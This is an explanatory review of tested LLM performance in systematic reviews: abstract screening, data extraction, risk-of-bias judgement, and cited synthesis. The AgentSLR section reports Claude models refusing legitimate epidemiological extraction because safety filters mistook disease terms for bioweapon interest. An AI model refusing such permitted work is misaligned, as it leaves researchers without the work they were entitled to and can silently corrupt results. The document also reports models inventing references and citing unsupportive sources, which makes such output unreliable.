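Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested a newer model on data with a realistic imbalance between relevant and irrelevant abstracts. They reran the searches of 25 Cochrane reviews and had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Thinking rank 144,120 abstracts by likely inclusion. If reviewers had read only the top 15%, they would have found 79.4% of the papers reporting main results and 65.1% of the supplementary papers, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. The lowest-ranked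 main paper came below 89% of the abstracts. The researchers conclude that people still need to review every abstract.

That conclusion is fair for the method Sung and colleagues tested, but it doesn't apply to LLM screening in general. Ranking thousands of abstracts is a different task from judging each one against a list of criteria, and a single relevant paper ranked too low determines how far down the list the reviewer has to read. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have improved the ranking.

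Screening seems harder for both people and AI when the criteria are less definite. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze. A paper could mention eye tracking but be irrelevant, or study social inference and be relevant without using the expected terms. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking kept 82.6% of the 316 studies that the team later confirmed as eligible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 83.9%. Two separate human screenings kept 82.9% and 82.3%.

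Sensitivity depended heavily on how many records the team gave the model at once. For the result above, GPT-5.4 received them in files of about 100. When it received all 1,131 at once, its sensitivity fell to 66.8%. Gemini 3 Thinking's sensitivity fell similarly, from 77.2% to 66.1%. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well with large batches, though only within one medical domain. Review teams can't assume that a model will match its published results if they submit their records differently.

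The studies the model kept also varied by chance from run to run. Two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions had almost the same sensitivity, but they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. A review relying on a single run would have missed about 15 of those 29 studies.

All these sensitivities are probably a little high. The Würzburg team read the full text of a record only if at least one of four chosen screenings, two by humans and two by LLMs, had kept it. An eligible study that all four rejected would therefore be missing from the figures. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the records that all four had rejected, and the team could not confidently exclude two of them on a second look.

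The most favourable result comes from a specialised product, Synthesa AI. *Validation of Synthesa AI, a Large Language Model-Based Screening Tool* reports that it screened 270,626 abstracts from 17 meta-analyses and kept all 163 of the included studies, while flagging only 1,797 abstracts for people to read. It also found 32 relevant studies that the original reviews had missed. If other teams can reproduce this on new reviews, the usual trade-off between sensitivity and workload will look much less severe. But 163 studies is a small sample for establishing near-perfect sensitivity, since a tool that misses 1% of relevant studies would still find all 163 about one time in five.

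Tests on published reviews also risk leakage, where the model has already seen the review, and so the right answers, during training. Researchers can reduce this risk by using reviews published after the model's training data ends, as Adam and colleagues did, or by testing during an ongoing review, as Figalová and colleagues did. Most researchers have done neither. All the models in these tests now have successors, so the low scores don't establish the limits of what AI can do.

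### Keeping a record if either model keeps it

When two screeners work under the OR rule, a record goes forward if either keeps it, so a relevant study is lost only if both reject it. If each had 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, like the screener in the earlier example, and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.25% of the relevant studies (0.05 × 0.05). But they would correctly reject only 81% of the irrelevant records (0.9 × 0.9). In a search with 10,000 records and 100 relevant studies, the number of irrelevant records kept would rise from 990 with one screener to 1,881 with two, and precision would fall from about 9% to 5%.

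*Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* tested the rule with GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 736 records from 16 Cochrane reviews published in May and June 2025. Used through their ordinary chat websites, the two models together kept all but one of the 330 relevant studies (99.7%), while Gemini alone kept 94.5% to 98.2% across runs. But the pair's specificity was 49.3%, compared with 62.3% to 67.0% for GPT-5 alone. Results were nearly the same when the models were used through their programming interfaces.

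The sensitivity is impressive, but nearly half of the test records were relevant, a far higher share than in a real search. With the same sensitivity and specificity on the 10,000-record example, the pair would keep about 5,000 irrelevant records along with the 100 relevant ones. Precision would be about 2%, and the team would still have to read half of the search results. These figures may overstate the problem. The reference standard was the final full-text decision, so a careful person reading only the abstracts would also have kept some of the records counted as errors. A full search also contains many plainly irrelevant records that are easy to reject.

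Sanghera and colleagues found the same pattern with the older models. On their 800 records, 66 combinations of two LLMs, or of an LLM and a person, kept every relevant study. The best precision among them was 0.458, and it dropped to 0.145 on the full search results. The team tried a very large number of combinations, so some of these 66 probably kept every relevant study partly by luck.

The rule works well only if the screeners make different mistakes. In the gaze study, the two GPT-5.4 runs missed 55 and 54 eligible studies, and 40 of those were missed by both. If the errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been only about nine. Running one model twice removes some of the chance variation but doesn't correct misreadings that both runs share. Adding the lead reviewer's decisions to GPT-5.4's first run raised sensitivity to 97.2%, while the two human screenings together reached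 98.1% and kept almost the same number of records. That comparison probably favours people, because the lead reviewer also made the final decisions on the full texts.

A team can also use an AND rule, which keeps a record only if both screeners accept it. This reduces the reading, but a relevant study is lost if either screener rejects it. The rule would be reasonable for a quick look at a topic but a bad choice for a review that needs all the evidence.

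### Giving lost studies more weight

In the 10,000-record example, a program that rejects everything is 99% accurate, and something similar has happened in practice. *LLM4SCREENLIT*, by Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, describes a benchmark in which Gemma 7B, a small Google model, rejected all 4,496 records, including 172 relevant ones, and was still 96.2% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the relevant records but had a lower accuracy of 91.8%. Recent papers still report accuracy prominently. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* gives accuracy figures approaching 90% for GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on joint-replacement infections, but accuracy alone does not show how many relevant studies each model missed.

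One reason that Madeyski and colleagues want full confusion matrices is that readers could then put their own price on a lost study. Of the five papers in their sample that claimed savings in workload, none counted the cost of missed studies. They also recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the screener's decisions follow the reference standard. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing:

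MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP is the number of relevant records kept, FN relevant records rejected, FP irrelevant records kept and TN irrelevant records rejected. The ordinary MCC treats rejecting a relevant record and keeping an irrelevant one as equally bad. The weighted version counts each relevant record several times by multiplying both TP and FN by a weight, with ten as the suggested default, before applying the formula.

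The set of 9,695 software-engineering articles mentioned earlier, of which 515 were relevant, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The models are from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Relevant studies lost | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
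| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.093 | 0.228 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on accuracy, even though it lost most of the evidence. GPT-4o scored highest on the weighted measure. GPT-4.1 nano lost the fewest studies, but its weighted score was lower because it left the team with most of the reading. The ordinary and weighted versions ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where the team could compare them.

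The default weight of ten, which Madeyski and colleagues call conservative based on software-engineering reviews, is less cautious in fields where relevant records are much rarer. In the 10,000-record example, the screener that loses 5 relevant studies and keeps 990 irrelevant records has a weighted MCC of 0.64. A screener that loses 40 relevant studies and keeps only 50 irrelevant records scores higher, at 0.73, although few medical reviewers would prefer it. With a weight of 30, which one paper in Madeyski and colleagues' sample used, the first screener scores 0.79 and the second 0.72.

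Setting a limit on missed studies avoids this problem. Madeyski and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance what share of the relevant studies it is acceptable to miss, test the model on a random sample of their own records, and return to human screening or change the prompt or model if the model misses more than that. But the sample must be large when few records are relevant. If 1% of records are relevant, 500 random records will contain about five relevant ones, far too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 80%.

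### Which studies go missing, and what that does to the result

AI screeners are most likely to miss studies whose records are unclear about what was done. An abstract may omit the participants' ages or mention the relevant outcome only in passing. The usual safeguard is to let the model answer "unclear" and send those records on to full-text reading. Figalová and colleagues did this, but their models still rejected at least about a sixth of the eligible studies.

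Sanghera and colleagues removed 8,604 records without abstracts, nearly 7% of their data, before testing the models. A real review can't drop such records, so the results may overstate how well the models would do on a whole search. Models may also miss studies with unusual designs, as the misread registries showed, and supplementary papers like those GPT-5 ranked low. A supplementary paper may be the only place where a trial reports a particular subgroup or outcome.

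The tests are less informative about studies that are not in English or not published in journals. Sung and colleagues used only English abstracts and left out grey literature (government reports, theses and other work that journals don't publish). Adam and colleagues chose reviews whose included studies were all in English. LLMs can read many languages, so the greater risk is probably that the search will miss a study because an index of mainly English academic papers may not contain it.

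The effect of a lost study on a meta-analysis depends on its weight and on how far its result differs from the rest. In the simplest type of meta-analysis, the change is:

change in pooled effect = share of weight ÷ (1 − share of weight) × (pooled effect − lost study's effect)

Suppose that all the trials together show that exercise classes prevent 10 falls per 100 people, and that one large trial with 40% of the weight found only 4. If the review missed that trial, its estimate would rise by 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 4, to 14 falls prevented, and the confidence interval would be about 29% wider. If it instead missed five tiny trials with a combined 1% of the weight, the estimate would hardly change, even if those trials had found 30 falls prevented. Random-effects models, which allow the true effect to differ between trials, spread the weight more evenly, so small trials affect the estimate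 more.

Missing studies at random mostly makes the estimate less precise, but missing them in a pattern can bias it. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, so a search that covers only journals tends to make treatments look better than they are. A larger set of trials with the same gap would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

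## Can AI extract data and judge study quality correctly?

LLMs usually detect when a paper contains data that a review needs. In published tests, they have been much less reliable at recording the right value for the right group of people and at judging how trustworthy the study is. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a better guide to which tasks are difficult than to what current models can do.

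### Why extraction is more than copying

A trial of exercise classes may report falls at six and twelve months, for all participants and for those over 80, with and without adjusting for differences between the groups. All of these numbers are correct, but the meta-analysis probably needs only one. The extractor has to know which one the protocol specifies and find it, sometimes in a table whose footnotes change what the number means.

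Studies of infectious disease often report even more estimates, broken down by age, place or time. Suppose a paper on Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa, reports that 15% of hospital patients died, but only 1% of everyone infected. If the extractor enters 15% as the death rate for everyone infected, someone checking quickly will find that number in the paper, but the review will make the disease look 15 times as deadly as it is.

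An extractor can misread statistics in a similar way. Papers often give an average followed by ± and a second number, without saying whether that number is the standard deviation (how much people vary) or the standard error (how uncertain the average is). The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of 100 it is a tenth as large. If the extractor records that standard error as the standard deviation, the result looks ten times as precise as it is and gets 100 times its proper weight in the simplest type of meta-analysis.

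The extractor also has to separate a paper's own findings from those it cites. If three papers mention the same outbreak as background, a careless extractor records three outbreaks. Current tools still seem to have trouble with a related task, telling papers that discuss a topic substantially from those that mention it in passing. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, McGuire (2026) gave three AI tools all 102 papers from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The tools identified all 18 papers that discussed it substantially, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the 84 papers with only passing mentions as substantial. Even with the best tool, about two thirds of the papers classified as substantial mentioned the plume only in passing.

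### How AgentSLR works

*AgentSLR* (Padarha, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of AI extraction. The team, mostly from Oxford and Imperial College London, built a system that searches three databases, screens the records, converts PDFs to text, extracts the data and drafts a report. They used it to review research on nine pathogens that the World Health Organization considers likely to cause serious epidemics, including Ebola and Zika.

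The reference standard was the work of the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group, a team of epidemiologists that is reviewing the research on the same nine pathogens. Its reviews of seven of them had considered about 60,000 articles. AgentSLR could get free full texts for 16,248 of these (27%), and the tests of screening used that subset. The tests of extraction covered only Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika, because the human data for the other three were unfinished or inconsistently formatted.

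AgentSLR extracts three kinds of data. Parameters are numbers such as the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Transmission models are the mathematical models a paper uses to simulate how a disease spreads. Outbreak records give dates, places, cases and deaths.

The LLM enters the data into forms, and ordinary code rejects any value that a field doesn't allow. This eliminated formatting errors in the LLM's records. By contrast, up to 23% of the epidemiologists' own transmission-model records for a given pathogen had invalid entries, which the researchers removed before scoring. But the code can't detect a wrong answer that the field allows.

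The main tests used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The newest of the five dates from January 2026, and all now have successors.

The results don't show how well Claude extracts data because Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both stopped responding partway through the task. The researchers had the same problem with every Claude model above version 4.0. They attribute the refusals to safety filters that mistake epidemiological terms for signs of interest in biological weapons. Such refusals could cause errors in an automated review if the software records them as "no data found".

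### Three scores for three kinds of mistake

Padarha and colleagues score extraction in three parts. The detection score measures whether the system recognises that an article contains a certain kind of data. The count score compares how many records the system and the epidemiologists extracted from each article. If the epidemiologists extracted two records and the system extracted five, the system gets credit for two and a penalty for three, whatever the records contain.

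The field score compares the contents, which is harder because nothing in the data says which AI record corresponds to which human one. A program first gives every possible pair a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …

Each d measures the overlap between the two records in one field, as the number of values they share divided by the number that appear in either record. Each w is the weight of that field, and the weights add up to 1. The program then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

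Suppose the epidemiologists recorded an SEIR model with two interventions, quarantine and vaccination. An AI record of an SIR model with only vaccination gets 0 for the type and 0.5 for the interventions, so its similarity is 0.25 if the two fields have equal weight. If another AI record matches exactly, the program will normally pair that one with the epidemiologists' record. Any unpaired AI record lowers the count score but not the field score.

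The table gives the F1 scores for gpt-oss-120b, followed by precision and recall in brackets:

| | Detecting data | Counting records | Filling fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.66 (0.51, 0.92) | 0.59 (0.83, 0.47) | 0.54 (0.52, 0.57) |
| Transmission models | 0.91 (0.90, 0.91) | 0.68 (0.52, 0.99) | 0.67 (0.63, 0.74) |
| Outbreaks (Lassa and Zika only) | 0.61 (0.63, 0.76) | 0.69 (0.66, 0.72) | 0.79 (0.85, 0.76) |

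Parameters had the lowest field score. The system detected 92% of the parameter types that the epidemiologists had found, but it produced fewer than half as many records as it should have, and only a little over half of the field values in the matched records were right. Multiplying the last two recall figures suggests that it recovered roughly a quarter of the epidemiologists' parameter data, though both figures are averages and don't combine exactly. For transmission models, by contrast, it found almost every record but added nearly as many extra ones.

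The system did well on fields with a few clear options, such as the method behind an estimate or whether a transmission model includes chance. It did much worse on the estimated values and the population they describe, which matter most to anyone combining the estimates.

None of the five LLMs averaged above 0.67 on the field score, and the best field score for parameters was 0.59. GPT-5.2 scored highest on outbreaks and GLM-4.7 on transmission models. More expensive models did not reliably score higher. At the prices the researchers used, a review would cost about $1,348 with GPT-5.2 and about $14 with gpt-oss-120b, but their average scores across the whole process were almost the same.

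Padarha and colleagues think the similar scores reflect a ceiling set by the task, because papers report their data so inconsistently that even people have to guess. That is plausible for unlabelled numbers after a ±. But the five models were all released within six months, so their scores can't establish where the ceiling is. A later model may be better at working out what a paper means.

### What the epidemiologists made of the output

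Automatic scoring can penalize a system for finding something the human reviewers missed, so the researchers asked six epidemiologists to grade samples of gpt-oss-120b's records against the papers. The epidemiologists considered 66% of the parameter records, 61% of the outbreak records and 40% of the transmission-model records relevant. In the relevant records, they judged about 80% of the fields correct, well above the automatic scores.

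The true accuracy is probably between the two. Exact matching penalises some reasonable answers, but the graders could see the AI's answer, and people may accept a plausible value they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The graders also rated the system's overall competence from 1 to 7, where 4 meant usable with moderate supervision. The average ratings were 4.2 for parameters, 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for transmission models.

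The graders still found the system helpful because irrelevant records were usually easy to spot and delete, and correcting a draft took less effort than starting from nothing. However, the system sometimes confused a paper's new findings with results cited from earlier work, and it left out details that a human reader would have inferred from context. A separate trial has tested AI extraction with human verification.

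### Paywalls, speed and changing claims

AgentSLR's scores come from open-access papers, which might differ from paywalled ones. To check this, the researchers used library subscriptions to get 1,004 paywalled articles and compared AgentSLR's performance on them with its performance on a matched open-access sample. The F1 score for parameter extraction was 0.70 on the paywalled papers and 0.73 on the open-access ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Full-text screening was slightly better on the paywalled papers.

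The open-access limit probably doesn't distort the extraction scores much, but it would still be a serious problem in a real review, because a system that can read only 27% of the articles can't extract anything from the rest. In McGuire's test, library access raised the number of relevant articles found by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 42 to 82 out of 102, and the number found by Claude Code from 15 to 79.

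AgentSLR took about 20 hours per pathogen, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work, which makes it 19.3 times as fast. The team also reports a 58-fold speed-up, but that figure assumes the computer runs day and night while people work eight-hour days. The human estimate is based on typical times per article supplied by one member of the epidemiologists' group. Neither comparison includes the time needed to check the AI's output.

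The team's description of its results has changed. An early version claims in its abstract that AgentSLR "achieves performance comparable to human researchers", though elsewhere it recommends keeping people involved. *AgentSLR* (2026), the version accepted by a machine-learning workshop in May, keeps the claim. A later version, out by early June, says that the models are not yet reliable enough for unsupervised use. The later wording fits the evidence better, because a system that produces fewer than half of the expected parameter records isn't comparable to the people who produced them.

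AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster but will still need human oversight, according to a paper from Oxford and Imperial reported in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (3 December 2026). The universities and the speed-up match AgentSLR, so the paper is probably the published version of that work, though this is unconfirmed.

### Extracting results from randomised trials

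Treatment trials follow a more standard pattern than epidemiology papers, so they might be easier for an LLM. One open-source system extracts trial data with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The user supplies the protocol and a list of variables, and GPT-4o writes its own instructions for finding each variable before it reads the papers.

The developers refined these instructions on trials from a review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which included 290 trials in all. They then tested the system on five further trials from an update of that review, using both GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025:

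| | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on text fields | 68.8% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on numeric fields | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| Required values that the system got right | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| Required values that it got wrong | 30.3% | 18.6% |
| Required values that it left out | 7.8% | 6.5% |

The newer model was 13 or 14 percentage points more accurate on both kinds of field. But both models entered wrong values far more often than they left fields blank. Wrong values are more dangerous because they may go straight into the meta-analysis, whereas a blank field prompts the reviewer to look at the paper again.

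How the system asked for data also had a large effect, and the best method depended on the trials. When the developers had GPT-4o extract four variables at a time and asked it again about any it had reported as absent, accuracy on ten psoriasis trials rose from 84.4% to 96.3%. On the insomnia trials, the same method cut accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%. Almost every field had an answer in the psoriasis trials, but many of the insomnia fields should have been empty, and GPT-4o correctly left only about 3% of those blank. Asking a model again for a number that isn't in the paper may well produce a made-up one.

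The models may be capable of higher scores than these. Some values in the reference standard came from the trials' authors by private request, so no system could have found them in the papers. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, which may not have suited o3. But the test was easy and very small, since it used five trials from a familiar review.

The developers suggest that their system could replace one of the two human reviewers for text fields but not for numbers. Replacing a reviewer seems premature for reviews like the insomnia one, where even o3 got nearly a fifth of the text fields wrong, although careful people also make errors. Otto-SR, an AI system for clinical reviews, has reported higher extraction scores, but Padarha and colleagues point out that its developers used an LLM as a judge and labels that were corrected afterwards.

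The accuracy of Elicit's extraction feature also varies by data field and type of study, according to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on AI tools for academic search. A high average may come mostly from publication years and countries, so a team should ask a vendor for separate accuracy figures for the fields that matter to its review.

### What a risk-of-bias judgement requires

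A reviewer extracting a result needs to understand what the paper reports. Assessing the risk of bias also requires working out what might have gone wrong in the study, including problems the paper doesn't mention, and whether they would have changed the result.

RoB 2, the Cochrane tool for randomised trials, covers five domains: how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether people departed from their intended treatment, missing outcome data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they chose which results to report. The overall rating is at least as severe as the worst domain rating.

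Suppose a trial of exercise classes to prevent falls in older people lost track of 20% of the exercise group. An LLM can easily find that percentage. The reviewer must then judge whether people who fell were more likely to drop out, because if so, the classes will look more effective than they were. The paper may give no reasons for the dropouts, so the judgement depends on knowing something about older people and exercise classes.

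RoB 2 ratings also apply to a particular result, not to the whole trial. Knowing which group they were in could affect how participants reported their own falls, but it would hardly affect the recording of deaths. The same trial can therefore have a low risk of bias for deaths and a high risk for falls. An LLM that gives each paper a single rating has not done the assessment that RoB 2 describes.

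Judging studies without random assignment takes even more outside knowledge. Reviewers usually use a tool called ROBINS-I, for which they imagine an ideal randomised trial of the same question and consider how the real study falls short. For example, people who choose to join an exercise class are probably fitter than those who don't. Reviewers have to think of such differences before reading the paper, because its authors may have overlooked an important one.

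### How well LLMs have judged bias

The tests so far mostly used models from 2024 or earlier:

| Studies assessed | Models | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 randomised trials | ChatGPT and Claude, 2024 or earlier | 85% to 90% |
| Trials in 12 Cochrane drug reviews | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 | 41.8% to 87.3%, depending on the domain |
| 307 non-randomised studies, and 797 case reports and case series | GPT-4, from 2023 | 44% to 60% |

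The first and last rows come from studies in the review by Clark and colleagues. The second row, from *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review*, is the most informative because it reports each domain separately. Agreement was highest, at 87.3%, on how the researchers generated the random sequence. Papers often state this in a single phrase, such as "computer-generated random numbers", so the task is mostly reading.

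Agreement was lowest, at 41.8%, on selective reporting, which means publishing only some of the planned results. To judge this properly, a reviewer has to compare the paper with the trial's protocol or registry entry, so a model that has only the paper lacks the most important evidence. An agent that looks up the registry entry might do much better, but these figures don't show whether it would.

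Agreement figures can also flatter a model, just as accuracy can in screening. If reviewers rated 80 of 100 trials as low risk, a program that gave every trial that rating would agree with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In this example, the expected agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. A model with 87% agreement could therefore be very useful or hardly better than that program, depending on how many trials had each rating. Human reviewers also often disagree about risk of bias, so even an excellent model wouldn't reach 100% agreement.

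The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes that general-purpose LLMs have not shown enough agreement to make risk-of-bias judgements alone. Combining a person's answers with an LLM's may help with simple checklists, but the benefit falls sharply when the judgement depends on context. These conclusions fairly reflect the older tests, but current models might do better.

A model may also correctly rate a study as "high risk" but still give it as much credence as a sound one, which makes the rating of little use. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, 2026) found that all the models tested lacked the scepticism that human experts show towards low-quality findings. Reasoning didn't necessarily help, and larger models weren't consistently better.

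### How errors build up from step to step

A review can lose a lot of evidence even when every step looks good by itself. Suppose the search finds 95% of the relevant studies, each of the two screening stages keeps 95% of those it receives, and extraction correctly captures 90% of the data in the studies that remain:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

Out of 100 relevant studies, the search finds 95, about 90 remain after title-and-abstract screening, and about 86 remain after full-text screening. If each study holds the same amount of data, the review has about 77% of the relevant data after extraction. Perfect extraction would raise this to 86%, while a perfect search would raise it to only 81%.

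This multiplication is exact if each percentage describes only the studies that reached that step in the same review. But researchers usually test each step separately on a full set of relevant studies. Padarha and colleagues did this to stop errors in one step from affecting the score for the next. Anyone who multiplies these scores assumes that a study missed at one step would have been no more likely than any other to be missed at the next.

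That assumption often fails because the same studies are difficult at several steps. A trial with a vague abstract, for example, is hard both to find and to screen. If the losses overlap as much as possible, the review keeps 90% of the data, because the extractor would have got the data wrong for every study that an earlier step missed. If the losses never overlap, it keeps 75%. The 77% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the bottom of the range.

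The range of 75% to 90% assumes that each step performs as well in the full process as it did alone. The result can be even worse if one step damages the input to the next. For example, an extractor tested on clean tables will probably do worse on a table that software garbled while converting a PDF to text.

AgentSLR shows how much an extra screening step can reduce recall in practice. When gpt-oss-120b screened abstracts and then the full texts of the papers it kept, recall was 0.81. When it skipped the abstracts and read every full text, recall rose to 0.89. A model can read thousands of full papers, which is usually impractical for people. But reading every full text took 2.3 times as long, and text conversion cost about $303 instead of $37. Precision also fell from 0.75 to 0.68, so later steps had more irrelevant papers to remove.

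The 77% also doesn't show which data are missing. AgentSLR did worse on Zika papers and on studies that reported their estimates indirectly, so its errors weren't random. Some extraction errors will also be wrong numbers rather than blanks, and putting one large trial's standard error in the wrong column could change the review's result.

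## Can AI write the synthesis, and do its citations support it?

AI can write a fluent synthesis in minutes, and tools that search for real papers invent far fewer references than chatbots that answer from training alone. But in tests of models released up to early 2026, the cited pages often didn't support the sentences that cited them. Models from 2025 and earlier also did badly when studies disagreed. Ordinary statistical code can combine results correctly if someone chooses the right numbers to enter.

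A written synthesis can fail in four main ways, and giving the model real papers to work from helps with some much more than others:

| Failure | Example | Does retrieving real papers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A tai chi trial that nobody ran | Yes, if the system can cite only what it retrieved |
| Unsupported claim | A real trial of balance, cited as showing fewer fractures | Partly, because the model has the text but may misreport it |
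| Overgeneralised summary | "Exercise prevents falls", from one trial of women over 80 | Very little |
| Lopsided synthesis | The largest trial is missing, or counts no more than a tiny one | Only with omissions, and only if the search is thorough |

### References to papers that don't exist

An LLM working from its training alone produces authors, titles and journals by predicting likely text, so a plausible reference may match no paper. Such references can fool experts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes one with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field.

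Retrieval removes most of the need to guess. OpenScholar, built by the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, searches 45 million papers, all open-access like those AgentSLR relies on, and gives its model relevant passages to cite, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). A press summary by Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than experts' about 50% to 70% of the time and that its citations were about as accurate as theirs, whereas GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invented citations about 78% to 90% of the time. OpenScholar's developers still say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

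Invented references now regularly reach print. Two large audits from 2026 found that they are becoming more common, but the audits' estimates of how common they are differ widely. Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University published one of the audits in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the group found that the share of biomedical papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In total, the group found 4,046 invented references among the 97.1 million it checked, or about one in 24,000.

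Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher rate in the other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which examined 111 million references from four archives. They estimate that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, were invented (about one in 370), as were 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. If the trend continued through December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

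Some of the gap between the audits comes from the dates, since Topaz's total goes back to 2023, but most of it probably comes from the methods. Topaz's group checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of references, according to HealthDay (2026). An invented paper is less likely to have an identifier, so this audit probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues instead counted titles they couldn't find in three large indexes and subtracted the share that was already untraceable before LLMs. This catches more invented papers, but it also counts any increase in untraceable titles after 2022 that had another cause. Neither method shows who or what invented a given reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate manipulation are also possible causes.

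Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the untraceable references in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. Fabricated references also appear in literature reviews. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 of them in four of the 50 survey papers on AI it checked.

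In a properly run systematic review, the included studies come from a database search, so an invented study would have no record to screen and no results to extract. That protection doesn't extend to references in the introduction and discussion, or to reviews that got their list of studies from a chatbot.

Software can also check whether a source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two deep-research products and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The difference was largely due to Google's deep-research product, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of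 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. Developers who use a capable model can therefore largely eliminate invented links by adding this check.

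### Real sources that don't support the claim

When a model condenses passages from many sources and combines its notes into a report, it can attribute one study's number to another or leave out a condition. It may also write something from its training and cite a source that looks suitable. A link checker can't catch these errors because it doesn't check whether the cited page supports the sentence.

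Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often this happens. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, using 130 research questions. A program then paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page, and an LLM judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
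|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages will greatly overestimate how well the citations support the text. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

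As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. This is worrying for systematic reviews because they have to draw on many sources.

The scoring was strict, so these figures probably overstate the problem. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge unsure. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, which may have included the model's own linking remarks. An unsupported claim may also still be true. The questions were general ones answered from the web, where pages are less uniform than trial reports. All the models in the table now have successors.

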